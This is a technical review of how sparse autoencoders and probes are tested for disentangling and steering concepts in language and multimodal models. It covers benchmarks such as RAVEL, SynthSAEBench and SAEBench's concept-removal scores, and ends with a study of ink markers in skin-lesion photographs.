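A grammar generated the sentences by filling templates with words. Each sentence is active or passive, and in the present or past tense. Its sentiment is positive, neutral or negative, and its domain is news, science, fantasy or other. Together, the four concepts make 48 combinations. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is labelled active, present, positive and science. The researchers made 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing.

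The four concepts are normally independent. To correlate positive sentiment with science, the researchers repeated sentences that have both. If all 12 combinations of domain and sentiment start out equally common, positive science sentences must become about nine times as common as each other combination to give a correlation of 0.5. Repetition alone can't raise the correlation above 0.71, because the data still contain neutral science sentences and positive sentences about other subjects. A higher correlation requires leaving out some of those sentences.

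The two language models were Pythia-70M and the larger Gemma-2-2B. Both had already learned from ordinary text, and the researchers did not train them further, so the correlations could affect only the probes and autoencoders. They compared:

- probes, trained with labels, one for each concept value;
- ReLU autoencoders, which penalise the total activation;
- Top-K autoencoders, which keep only the 128 strongest latents for each input;
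- SpADE autoencoders, which activate latents according to the input's distance from learned points;
- sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs), which learn from the difference between the activations for two sentences.

They also tested published autoencoders trained on large amounts of ordinary text. The ReLU autoencoders were not very sparse. In Pythia, more than 40% of their latents were active at once, compared with 2.4% for Top-K and 0.2% for the published autoencoders.

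### Finding the best latent for each concept

Mueller and colleagues first scored the latents with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). For each concept value, such as "science", they found the latent whose activation correlated most strongly with that value in the training data. They then measured its correlation with the same value in test sentences where all the concepts were independent:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \rho_{\text{test}}(\hat{f}_j, z_j), \qquad \hat{f}_j = \arg\max_{f_i} \big|\rho_{\text{train}}(f_i, z_j)\big|$$

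Here $z_j$ is 1 if the sentence has value *j* and 0 otherwise. The researchers averaged first over the values of each concept, then over the four concepts. For probes, they used the output instead of a latent.

This design largely avoids the inflated scores that Joshi and colleagues found with correlated factors or too many latents. The factors are uncorrelated in the test sentences, and the researchers chose the latents on separate data. Even if they had chosen them on the test sentences, the best of 5,000 random latents would have had a correlation of only about 0.13, by Joshi and colleagues' approximation.

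Probes scored well above the autoencoders until the training correlation reached 0.9, where the probes' scores dropped sharply. Probes and SpADE were steady up to a correlation of 0.5 and then declined, while SSAEs were steady up to 1. SSAEs and Top-K were generally the best of the autoencoders trained on these sentences, although Top-K did less well on positive sentiment. The published autoencoders were about as good as the best of these. The pattern was similar when Mueller and colleagues correlated past tense with passive voice instead, except that the published autoencoders were much better at detecting past tense.

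The steady SSAE score does not show that these autoencoders can separate perfectly correlated concepts. At a correlation of 1, the science sentences in the training data are exactly the positive ones, so anyone who uses those data to choose the best latent for each label will choose the same latent twice. In the test sentences the labels are uncorrelated, so the squares of that latent's correlations with the two labels cannot add up to more than 1. The latent could have a correlation of 0.7 with both labels, but only by mixing the two concepts equally.

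Some generated text suggests such mixing in a Top-K autoencoder. The researchers used autoencoders to steer Gemma towards science after the words "Once upon a time." Gemma generated text about a little girl with a rare genetic disorder when the autoencoder had been trained without correlation, and about a "brave little girl" with a heart condition when the correlation was complete.

### One concept, many latents

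To find out why the MCCs were far below 1, Mueller and colleagues computed disentanglement and completeness with an extended version of Eastwood and Williams' framework. Disentanglement was high for every type of autoencoder, meaning that most latents helped predict only one concept. Completeness was low, so each concept was spread over many latents. Simple classifiers could still recover every concept almost perfectly from all the latents together.

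Suppose a quarter of the sentences are about science, and ten latents each respond to a different tenth of those sentences and to nothing else. Disentanglement is perfect because none of the ten responds to tense, voice or sentiment. But each latent misses 90% of the science sentences, so its correlation with the science label is only 0.28, compared with 1 for a latent that responds to all the science sentences and no others.

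Mueller and colleagues also arrived at roughly ten in practice, by training probes that could use only a limited number of latents. For most autoencoders, the probes stopped improving much at around that number, but for the ReLU autoencoders they were still improving at 50. One plausible reason the probes benefit from so many latents is that the grammar expresses each domain through many different words, so one latent might respond to "scientist" and another to "theory".

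The high disentanglement scores may overstate how well the autoencoders separated the concepts. The autoencoders had thousands of latents for only four concepts, and Joshi and colleagues found that such a surplus can raise the scores of latents that mix concepts.

### Steering one concept at a time

Mueller and colleagues tested how the latents affect the models' output by setting the best latent for each concept value to five times its highest activation in the training data, then converting the latents back into activations. They added back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, so that its errors could not be mistaken for effects of steering. They then used a probe on the model's final layer to measure how the log-odds of every concept value changed. Log-odds are a scale for probability with no upper or lower limit.

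Let $S_{ij}$ be the size of the change in value *j* when the researchers steer the latent for value *i*. The two scores are

$$\text{selectivity}_i = \frac{S_{ii}}{\sum_{j} S_{ij}}, \qquad \text{independence}_i = \frac{S_{ii}}{\sum_{j} S_{ji}}$$

Both sums leave out all values of the concept that *i* belongs to. Selectivity is high if a latent changes its own concept much more than it changes others. Independence is high if a concept responds to its own latent much more than to the latents for others. Here is an example with two latents and two concept values:

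| | Change in "science" | Change in "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Steer the science latent | +4 | +2 |
| Steer the positive latent | +1 | +3 |

The science latent has a selectivity of 4/2 = 2, and science has an independence of 4/1 = 4. These scores have no upper limit because the denominator excludes the intended effect. The denominators are larger in the real test, where a science latent can affect seven values of other concepts and a passive-voice latent can affect nine. A latent that changed everything equally would score 0.14 for science and 0.11 for the passive voice.

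The table gives the mean scores, with the best in brackets, for autoencoders trained with a low (0.1) or high (0.9) correlation between science and positive sentiment.

| Autoencoder, correlation | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 0.1 | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU, 0.9 | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.29 (0.52) |
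| Top-K, 0.1 | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Top-K, 0.9 | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.76 (1.25) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| SSAE, 0.1 | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| SSAE, 0.9 | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.72 (1.21) | 0.36 (0.83) |

Steering raised the intended concept, but the mean selectivity scores are all below 1, so the unintended effects typically added up to more than the intended one. A science latent with a selectivity of 0.3 changes each of the seven other values by about half as much as it changes science, on average. The best scores show that a few concepts were much easier to steer selectively. A higher training correlation did not consistently reduce selectivity. It lowered the Top-K scores in Pythia but raised them in Gemma.

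Mueller and colleagues had predicted the opposite failure. Because disentanglement was high and completeness low, they expected that each latent would not affect other concepts but might be too weak to change its own.

The strength of the steering may be part of the explanation. All the scores in the table are for steering at five times the highest normal activation, which takes the model well outside its usual range. The final-layer probes distinguished the concepts well on ordinary sentences, but they may not be accurate on such unusual activations.

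The side effects may also come from the language model rather than the autoencoder. Scientific prose uses the passive more than stories do, so a model trained on ordinary text might make the passive more likely whenever it is steered towards science. Even a latent that represented science perfectly would then have low selectivity. The grammar cannot rule this out, because it controls the autoencoders' training data but not the language models'. Steering along the supervised probes' directions would help distinguish the two explanations.

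### Side effects that add up

Two latents might also interact, so that steering both has a different effect from the sum of steering each alone. Mueller and colleagues call latents disjoint if this does not happen:

$$\Delta_{\text{both}}(z) = \Delta_{1}(z) + \Delta_{2}(z)$$

where $\Delta(z)$ is the change in the log-odds of concept value *z*. In the example above, disjoint latents would raise both "science" and "positive" by 5 when steered together, since 4 + 1 = 5 and 2 + 3 = 5. The effects add exactly, yet each latent still changes both concepts. An interaction would show up as some other total, such as a rise of 8 in "science".

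When the researchers steered two latents together, the actual combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects. They tested pairs of latents at five strengths, from 0.1 to 5 times the highest activation. For science and positive sentiment, the sum accounted for nearly all the variation in the combined effect, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00 in every case. They conclude that researchers have to change one concept and measure the other to establish that the two are independent, because showing that their latents do not interact is not enough.

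For the SSAEs, this result follows from the set-up. Mueller and colleagues trained them on the final layer, as the underlying theory recommends, and the linear probe also uses the final layer. Steering adds a fixed direction for each latent, and a linear probe's response to two added directions is always the sum of its responses to each. The results for the other autoencoders are more informative because these were in the middle layer, and later layers could have combined the two changes non-additively. Even there, R² could be high despite small interactions, because the steering strengths covered such a wide range that large effects dominate the comparison.

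Additive side effects are predictable, so someone who has measured them might be able to cancel them. In the example, steering the science latent at 1.2 times its original strength and the positive latent at −0.8 times would raise "science" by 4.8 − 0.8 = 4 and change "positive" by 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. This works only if the effects are also proportional to the steering strength, including when that strength is negative.

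### Latents that detect and latents that control

The latent that best detects science in a sentence may not be the one that makes the model write about science. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, examined 100 latents from each layer of two Gemma 2 models. For each latent, they listed the 20 tokens (words or parts of words) that its direction would most promote if it acted directly on the output. For the input score, they took the tokens that most strongly activate the latent and calculated what share of them are on this list. For the output score, they amplified the latent while the model read "In my experience," and measured how likely the top-ranked token from the list became as the next token.

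Few latents had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were high in early layers, output scores were high in the last third of layers, and both were low in the middle. One latent that detected the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Strong steering with it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary".

This could explain some of the poor selectivity, since Mueller and colleagues chose latents by how well they detected a concept and mostly steered in the middle layer. To check, they instead chose latents by their estimated effect on the final-layer probe. Steering then had much larger effects, but selectivity and independence were slightly lower overall, so choosing latents that control their concept did not remove the side effects. A more selective latent might still exist among the ten or so that carry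 each concept, because latents were chosen for a large intended effect, without regard to their side effects.

Arad and colleagues report that discarding latents with low output scores makes steering two to three times better on AxBench, a benchmark that rates whether the steered text contains the concept, reads fluently and follows instructions. That figure compares their results with the benchmark's published scores for autoencoders. In their own runs, the filter raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer (1.9 times as high) and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another (1.2 times). Simply asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07. These ratings do not measure whether steering also changed other concepts, so they provide little evidence of selectivity.

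### Changing a city's country and nothing else

Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that their sentences are much narrower than ordinary text and have only four concepts, all categorical. They present the test as a way to learn when steering fails, not how often it fails in practice. *RAVEL*, an earlier benchmark by Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), covers more concepts by using facts a language model has already learned. It has 3,552 cities, 928 Nobel laureates, 986 verbs, 563 physical objects and 799 occupations, each with four to six attributes. A city's attributes are its country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude.

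To test a method for finding the continent in a model's activations, the researchers give the model a prompt such as "Paris is in the continent of". They replace the part of the activations that the method identifies with the corresponding part from a sentence about Tokyo. The answer should change from Europe to Asia. If they make the same replacement while the model completes "People in Paris speak", the answer should still be French. The score is

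$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso})$$

where Cause is the share of answers about the target attribute that change to the other entity's value, and Iso is the share of answers about the remaining attributes that stay the same.

The table shows the results for Llama2-7B, in per cent, on entities or prompts that the methods had not seen in training.

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
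|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal component analysis | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

DAS learns which directions to replace by training on examples of the desired change. Multi-task DAS also trains on examples in which other attributes should stay the same.

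An edit that does nothing provides a baseline for these scores. It has a Cause of about 0 and leaves nearly all the other answers correct. Llama2-7B answered about 95% of the selected prompts correctly, so doing nothing would score roughly 48%, as much as the sparse autoencoder did. For the language of a city, the autoencoder's edit did almost nothing, changing the language only 5.0% of the time and leaving other attributes alone 91.8% of the time. Its reconstruction errors may also have lowered its score, since Huang and colleagues note that larger errors make the method less faithful to the model.

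For a city's country, the autoencoder had the opposite problem:

| Method, on new cities | Country changes | Other attributes stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 70.0% | 40.4% |
| DAS | 83.8% | 30.1% |
| Multi-task DAS | 65.6% | 82.7% |

Of the three methods, DAS was the best at changing the country, but it also disturbed the other attributes the most. Training it to protect those attributes made it far more selective, though somewhat less effective at changing the country. Measuring only whether a method can change the intended concept would therefore have favoured the version with the most side effects.

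Even multi-task DAS could not separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. All five supervised methods had difficulty with these pairs, so Huang and colleagues suggest that the model itself may link the attributes. Some links are reasonable: once a model treats Paris as a Japanese city, it makes sense for it to output that people there speak Japanese, but *RAVEL* counts this as an error. The grammar avoids this problem because any tense can go with any domain, whereas no real city is in both Japan and Europe.

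Sparse autoencoders have done better in a newer version of *RAVEL* that learns from examples which latents to replace. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues report scores of about 0.72 to 0.74 for one type of autoencoder in Gemma-2-2B. They also trained autoencoders in which each latent's direction had to stay close to its random starting direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). These scored up to 0.78, so they argue that a high score does not prove that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

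However, a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point still has a lot of room to learn, because it can have a similarity of 0.6 with any one direction at right angles to that starting point. When the researchers kept the directions completely fixed, the score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, at best about halfway between the scores for doing nothing and for ordinary training. The test therefore distinguishes ordinary autoencoders from ones with entirely random directions, but not from ones that can adjust their random directions moderately.

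Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured how much the scores vary by chance. Over five repeats on one published autoencoder, the combined score averaged 0.706 with a standard deviation of 0.001, while Cause averaged 0.676 with a standard deviation of 0.019. Chanin also trained four similar autoencoders from three random starting points, and Cause ranked a different autoencoder best for each starting point. A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing, and Chanin could not check *RAVEL* against known features because *RAVEL* requires a real language model, whose true features are unknown.

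## Synthetic activations with known features

Labelled sentences cannot show which features a language model actually uses. A grammar can mark a sentence as past tense, but the model might encode tense as one feature, as several for different kinds of verb, or only as part of something broader. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) avoids this problem by training sparse autoencoders on artificial activations, which a program generates from 16,384 known features without a language model. Even the best autoencoders recovered the features imperfectly. An audit in May 2026 used the same data to show that two common scores for autoencoders are unreliable.

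Without a list of features, researchers mostly judge an autoencoder by how accurately it reconstructs activations with a given number of active latents. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an autoencoder with unlimited latents could reconstruct activations perfectly with one active latent at a time by giving each activation its own latent, which would explain nothing. Their eight tests add labelled concepts such as professions and languages, but these involve only a fraction of an autoencoder's latents.

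### How the program makes one activation

Each feature has a fixed direction in a space of 768 dimensions. Since there are about 21 times as many features as dimensions, the directions have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. The program starts with random directions and pushes them apart, but a feature's direction still has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour, on average. To make an activation, the program then takes five steps:

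1. It draws a random number $g_i$ for every feature from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. It switches on each feature whose number exceeds a threshold. A feature that should be active 5% of the time has a threshold of 1.64. The intended frequencies run from 40% for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest.
3. It gives each active feature a strength, on average between 4 and 5.
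4. It applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, which form 128 trees. Each feature above the bottom level has four children, as "animal" might have "dog" and "bird". The program switches off any child whose parent is off, keeps at most one child per parent, and makes the child stronger when the parent is stronger.
5. It multiplies each direction $d_i$ by the feature's strength $c_i$, which is zero for inactive features, and adds everything up with a constant offset $b$:

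$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{16384} c_i d_i + b$$

If "animal" has strength 5 and "dog" has strength 4, the activation contains five times the animal direction plus four times the dog direction. These names are only for illustration, as the features have no meaning. About 34 features are active at once. A child can be active only when its parent is, so the program raises the child's probability in step 2 to compensate. If a child should be active 2% of the time and its parent is active 10% of the time, the program starts from a probability of 20% and adds a correction for competing siblings.

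Correlation enters in the first step. The numbers for different features share 25 random components:

$$g_i = \sum_{k=1}^{25} F_{ik}\,\varepsilon_k + \sqrt{\delta_i}\,\eta_i$$

Here the $\varepsilon_k$ are shared by all features, $\eta_i$ belongs to feature *i* alone, and $\delta_i$ keeps the variance at 1. Two features with similar weights $F$ tend to fire together. In the standard version, the weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, so the correlation between two features' numbers typically has a magnitude of about 0.05. This correlation is weak compared with the link between a parent and its child.

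### Why training merges correlated features

An autoencoder with too few latents can reduce its reconstruction error by merging features that occur together. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows this with two features at right angles and an autoencoder with a single latent. Both features have strength 1. The first is active alone 30% of the time, both are active 10% of the time, and the second is never active alone.

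If the latent's direction is exactly that of the first feature, the autoencoder reconstructs the first feature perfectly and misses the second. If the autoencoder uses the same direction to read the activation and to rebuild it, the average error is lowest when that direction tilts towards the second feature, with components of 0.96 along the first feature and 0.29 along the second.

| Active features | Share of activations | Squared error, pure latent | Squared error, merged latent |
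|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 30% | 0 | 0.08 |
| Both | 10% | 1 | 0.45 |
| Average | | 0.10 | 0.07 |

The merged latent produces frequent small errors instead of occasional large ones, which lowers the average error by 30%. But it no longer represents a single concept. When the first feature is active alone, the reconstruction also contains some of the second, and steering along the latent would change both.

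Penalising active latents does not prevent this merging, because the merged latent is active as often as the pure one. If the second feature can also occur alone, the merged latent is active more often than the pure one, and Chanin and colleagues found that a strong enough penalty then restored the pure direction. When the two features tended to exclude each other, the latent included a negative component of the second feature, and the penalty again made no difference. With two latents, the autoencoder learned both features correctly, whether the correlation was positive or negative.

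How well an autoencoder recovers the true features also depends on how many latents are allowed to be active. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) used synthetic activations with 11 active features on average. Autoencoders with 11 active latents learned the true features exactly. With 18, many latents were still correct, but with 5, every latent mixed features together.

To look for merging in a real model, Chanin and colleagues trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2b, then continued training each one with and without 64 extra latents. If an old latent had absorbed part of a feature that now got its own latent, the old latent's direction should shift along the new one. The old latents shifted more along the new directions than along random ones, especially in autoencoders with 4,096 latents or fewer, and the effect persisted at 65,536. Random directions are a lenient comparison because new latents point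 in directions that are common in the activations, and old latents may drift along those directions for reasons other than merging.

### How well autoencoders recover the features

For the standard test, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, on 200 million activations. They used fewer latents than features because this is probably also the case for autoencoders trained on language models.

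Recovery was measured in two ways. The first is a version of the MCC that compares the directions of paired latents and features by cosine similarity, instead of correlating their activations. The second, F1, measures how closely a latent's activity matches its feature's presence. It combines precision, the share of a latent's activations in which its feature is present, with recall, the share of the feature's appearances in which the latent is active. Allowing more active latents raised recall and lowered precision.

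No autoencoder had an F1 above about 0.88, while supervised probes for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974. The information was therefore in the activations, but the autoencoders did not fully separate it. The comparison favours the probes somewhat, because the researchers tuned a threshold for each probe to maximise F1 but counted a latent as active whenever it was above zero.

Matryoshka autoencoders, which also have to reconstruct each activation from their first 128, 512 and 2,048 latents alone, recovered the features best, although their reconstructions were relatively poor. Matching pursuit autoencoders, which choose latents one at a time to explain whatever remains of the activation, had the best reconstructions but poor recovery. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions to make the directions overlap more, the matching pursuit autoencoders explained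 even more of the variation in the activations but their MCC and F1 fell, so they would have seemed to be improving if judged only by reconstruction error.

Stronger correlation between features had a similar but smaller effect. It improved reconstruction for every type except Matryoshka, an exception the researchers attribute to latents that almost never fired. F1 fell slightly and MCC showed no clear pattern. The experiment covered a narrow range of correlations, so it was unlikely to show a larger effect. The researchers raised the standard deviation of the weights from 0 to 0.25, but their program shrinks all the weights if any feature's variance would otherwise exceed 1. By their formula, this keeps the typical correlation below about 0.08. They suggest that overlap and hierarchy, which is itself an extreme form of correlation, had more influence than the other correlations.

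### Removing gender from a probe

One *SAEBench* test, spurious correlation removal (SCR), comes from an experiment by Marks, Rager and colleagues in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). They trained a classifier on a small language model's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. On a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, the classifier was right about profession 61.9% of the time, and its answers matched gender 87.4% of the time.

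Marks and colleagues then identified 67 sparse autoencoder features that contributed to the classifier's answers. They read the texts that activated each one, judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%, while agreement with gender fell to 54.0%, close to chance. They chose the features without using gender labels. Removing 55 ordinary neurons instead gave an accuracy of only 75.5%, even though the researchers used the balanced data to choose them.

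*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) proposed turning such tasks into scores for autoencoders, and Karvonen and colleagues included two in their collection. SCR is the share of the lost accuracy that the removal restores:

$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{balanced}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

$A_{\text{biased}}$ and $A_{\text{after}}$ are the biased probe's accuracies before and after the removal, and $A_{\text{balanced}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained on balanced data. In the original experiment $A_{\text{balanced}}$ was 93.0%, which gives an SCR of (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. The automated test uses labels instead of human judgement to choose which latents to remove. It removes a fixed number of latents, those whose average activation differs most between texts about men and women, so it doesn't test whether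 a person could have recognised them.

The other score, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), uses several classes, such as four professions, with a probe for each. The test removes the latents that most affect one probe. If that probe loses 20 percentage points of accuracy and the other three lose 5 on average, the TPP is 0.15. Steering and *RAVEL* can succeed by changing a few of a concept's latents, but these two tests require removing all of them. A high score should therefore mean that a small group of latents represents the whole concept and little else.

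Karvonen and colleagues ran their tests on more than 200 autoencoders. The Matryoshka type did best on spurious correlation removal (SCR), and most other types did worse as the number of latents grew from about 4,000 to 65,000. Because the true features were unknown, they could not tell whether a higher score meant better latents.

### Testing the scores on a perfect autoencoder

For the audit, Chanin rebuilt SCR, TPP and sparse probing with synthetic features in place of professions and gender. Sparse probing trains a classifier on only the few latents most relevant to a concept and measures its accuracy. Chanin tested 35 autoencoders, covering five types at seven levels of sparsity. Chanin also constructed a perfect autoencoder with the true directions and exact strengths of the 4,096 most common features, so its MCC and F1 were both 1.

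With ten latents removed, the usual setting, the perfect autoencoder had a lower SCR score than 11 of the 35 trained ones. One likely reason is that the number of removals is fixed. A perfect autoencoder has one latent per feature, so if a spurious cue consists of one feature, only one latent needs to be removed, and the other nine represent other features.

Chanin then ranked the trained autoencoders by each score and by MCC. The table shows how well the rankings agreed, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

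| Score (latents removed or used) | Fewest | Middle | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR (10, 100, 500) | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| TPP, features outside the 4,096 most common | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 |
| Sparse probing, single features (1, 4, 16) | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
| Sparse probing, features outside the 4,096 most common | +0.01 | +0.23 | +0.19 |

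Better autoencoders tended to get lower SCR scores when 500 latents were removed. Removing that many may also remove latents for the intended cue. If an autoencoder represents that cue with a single latent, removing that latent destroys all the information about the cue, whereas a worse autoencoder that spreads the cue over many latents keeps some of it.

TPP, at its usual setting of ten, had almost no relation to MCC. It agreed with MCC better for rare features, which the autoencoders were unlikely to have learned, than for common ones. Chanin included the rare features as a control and suspects that TPP partly measures mixing between features.

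In the audit, SCR's agreement with MCC was still positive with 20 latents removed, the number Karvonen and colleagues used for their main results, but it was negative by 50. Their finding about Matryoshka autoencoders also has independent support, because that type had the best MCC and F1 on the synthetic activations.

Chanin also repeated the test on three variants of the synthetic data, and agreement for SCR ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. This is weak evidence of instability because each variant had only five trained autoencoders, and moving one of the five from first place to last reduces perfect agreement to zero.

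### The same scores on a real model

Chanin trained four autoencoders on activations from Gemma-2-2b and scored them repeatedly over 1.5 billion tokens of text. Sparse probing scores rose during training. SCR scores with ten latents removed fell for two of the four, in one case by 0.065 per billion tokens. Five repeated evaluations of a published autoencoder had a standard deviation of 0.008, so a fall of that size is unlikely to be noise. TPP scores with 50 or more latents removed fell for all four.

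The argument assumes that an autoencoder's features improve as it trains. Reconstruction improved, but merging can improve reconstruction while making latents worse, so a falling score could be correct. This is less likely here because scores rose both on sparse probing and on a test of how accurately written descriptions predict a latent's activity.

With 16 latents, sparse probing barely distinguished good synthetic autoencoders from mediocre ones. Its accuracy on single features was above 99% for almost all of them, although their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Its results also agreed less with F1 than with MCC, and Chanin counted agreement with either metric as a success.

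Sparse probing ignores the directions that an autoencoder uses to rebuild activations. When Chanin shuffled these directions among the latents of a published autoencoder, the sparse probing score stayed at 0.86, while SCR fell from 0.21 to about zero. Steering with the shuffled autoencoder would have added the wrong directions. SCR can therefore detect a badly broken autoencoder, though it is unreliable for ranking working ones. But Chanin recommends against using SCR or TPP at all, and considers a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets the most reliable test in the collection.

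### Concepts that form curves

In the synthetic activations, every feature is a single direction, as sparse autoencoders assume, but some concepts in language models have a different shape. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B's activations for the days of the week, years, colours and temperatures lie on curves or curved surfaces, with similar values close together. Moving the activations step by step from the centre of those for "Wednesday" to the centre of those for "Thursday" changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the shape affects its output.

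A curved concept may not have a unique list of true features. If the seven days of the week lie on a circle, an autoencoder could use a small group of latents that span the circle's plane, or seven latents, one for each day. It could also rotate the first group within the plane. All of these could reconstruct the days well, but an MCC based on any one of them would give the others lower scores. The rotated Gaussian variables of Locatello and colleagues had the same ambiguity.

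Bhalla and colleagues built a synthetic test with 48 known shapes, such as circles, spheres and spirals, in a 128-dimensional space. Autoencoders represented a shape most compactly when about four latents were active. When fewer were active, unrelated groups of latents covered different parts of the shape, and when more were active, many were redundant at each point. In Llama, five types of autoencoder all used far more latents than the shapes required. To represent calendar years, they used many latents that responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, and others that responded to the decade. These latents are understandable individually, but none represents the year itself. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this also explains why steering with one latent often works badly, since it pushes the activation off the curve.

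They could recover some of the shapes afterwards by grouping latents that were active together or that excluded each other, though they call this approach unreliable. A design that recovered shapes well might be valuable for real models and still score no higher on *SynthSAEBench*, which contains no curves.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge the limitation, but argue that failure under this assumption is still informative. Every feature in the synthetic data is a single direction, and the autoencoders still fail. Overlap, correlation, hierarchy and a shortage of latents are enough to cause errors. People often attribute autoencoders' failures on language models to features that may not be single directions, but this can't be the whole explanation.

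That reply is sound, but the conditions are favourable only in this respect. The shortage of latents by itself encourages merging, and the researchers regard overcoming it as part of the task. They also had to guess how much the directions overlap. They estimate that the standard version has as much overlap as a billion features would have in a model the size of Gemma-2-2b, and more than trillions of features would have in a large modern model. If real features overlap less, an autoencoder could do better on a language model than on the synthetic activations.

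## From synthetic tests to medical and natural images

A method that works on synthetic data can fail on photographs. In the test with letters and boxes, for example, heatmaps got worse when photographs of stadiums replaced the black background. Photographs also lack a known correct explanation. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* points out that researchers can't assume the bird is the correct region in a photograph of a bird, because a network may also use the background. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025), which compares explanation methods on natural images and brain scans, calls for separate validation in each field. Three recent studies combine controlled data with real or realistic images, and each leaves some steps untested.

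### Ranking thousands of words

Janizek and colleagues developed visual concept ranking for large multimodal models, which take images and text as input and produce text. The user does not have to guess which concepts matter, because the method can test the 20,000 most common English words. It has four steps:

1. CLIP scores how well each word fits each image in a collection.
2. For each word, a linear model learns to predict these scores from the multimodal model's activations. Its weights, scaled to length 1, are the concept vector.
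3. The method calculates how much a small step along this vector would change the log-probability of an answer such as "malignant", and averages this over all the images.
4. It repeats the procedure on resampled images and keeps the words whose average differs significantly from zero.

A word's importance is therefore an average of sensitivities like those in TCAV, but it depends on their size as well as their sign. The significance test is lenient because all the repeats draw on the same images, so running more repeats can make even a tiny average significant.

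To validate the method, Janizek and colleagues trained OpenFlamingo-4B, an open multimodal model, to label simple pictures "positive" or "negative". They used eight pairs of features: red and green, left and right, top and bottom, one and many, horizontal and vertical, square and circle, empty and filled, striped and solid. For each pair they set five levels of correlation with the label and trained ten models per level. They then measured each feature's causal effect on 200 new pictures that contained every combination equally often:

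$$\text{effect} = \overline{P}(\text{positive} \mid \text{present}) - \overline{P}(\text{positive} \mid \text{absent})$$

If a model gives "positive" an average probability of 0.8 when red is present and 0.3 when it is absent, red has an effect of 0.5.

Across all 800 comparisons, the importance scores correlated with the measured effects at 0.53, accounting for about 28% of the variation. The correlation was above 0.6 for six of the pairs, but the method failed on the left/right and top/bottom pairs, for which heatmaps would be more suitable. For two of the successful pairs, the words the researchers had planned to use were not significant, so they used top-ranked words instead, such as "loops" for empty shapes and "spots" for filled ones. Choosing these words after seeing the results favours the method.

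A simpler score, which only correlates CLIP's scores with the model's answers, agreed slightly better with the measured effects. It is less reliable when the images used for the check differ from the training images, as in the example of the auditor and the hospital marker. Janizek and colleagues reproduced this situation with the six successful pairs. One feature always accompanied the positive label. The other appeared in 10% of the positive and 90% of the negative training images, but in 80% of the positive and 20% of the negative images used for the check. Visual concept ranking correctly gave the second feature a negative score in 92% of the 60 models, while the simpler score did so in 18%.

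The 92% figure depends on the researchers' assumption that any negative score was correct. But the first feature predicted the label perfectly, so some models may have learned to ignore the second.

### Ink, scalps and pacemaker wires

Janizek and colleagues then used the method to test a smaller model, OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, on photographs of skin lesions. Adding labelled examples to the prompt made it more accurate on dark skin and less accurate on light skin. The words that raised the probability of "malignant" included "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (spots caused by bleeding under the skin), except on light skin when the prompt contained examples. The photographs that scored highest for these words showed blue or purple ink, which dermatologists use to mark lesions for biopsy.

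To test whether ink affected the answer, the researchers generated pictures of light and dark skin and added four purple dots to each. The dots had an effect in the three settings where the ranking had predicted one, but not on light skin with examples in the prompt. For OpenFlamingo-4B, words such as "neck", "teeth" and "hair" lowered the probability of "malignant". Consistent with this, the model gave generated pictures of faces and scalps a lower probability of being malignant than pictures of plain skin.

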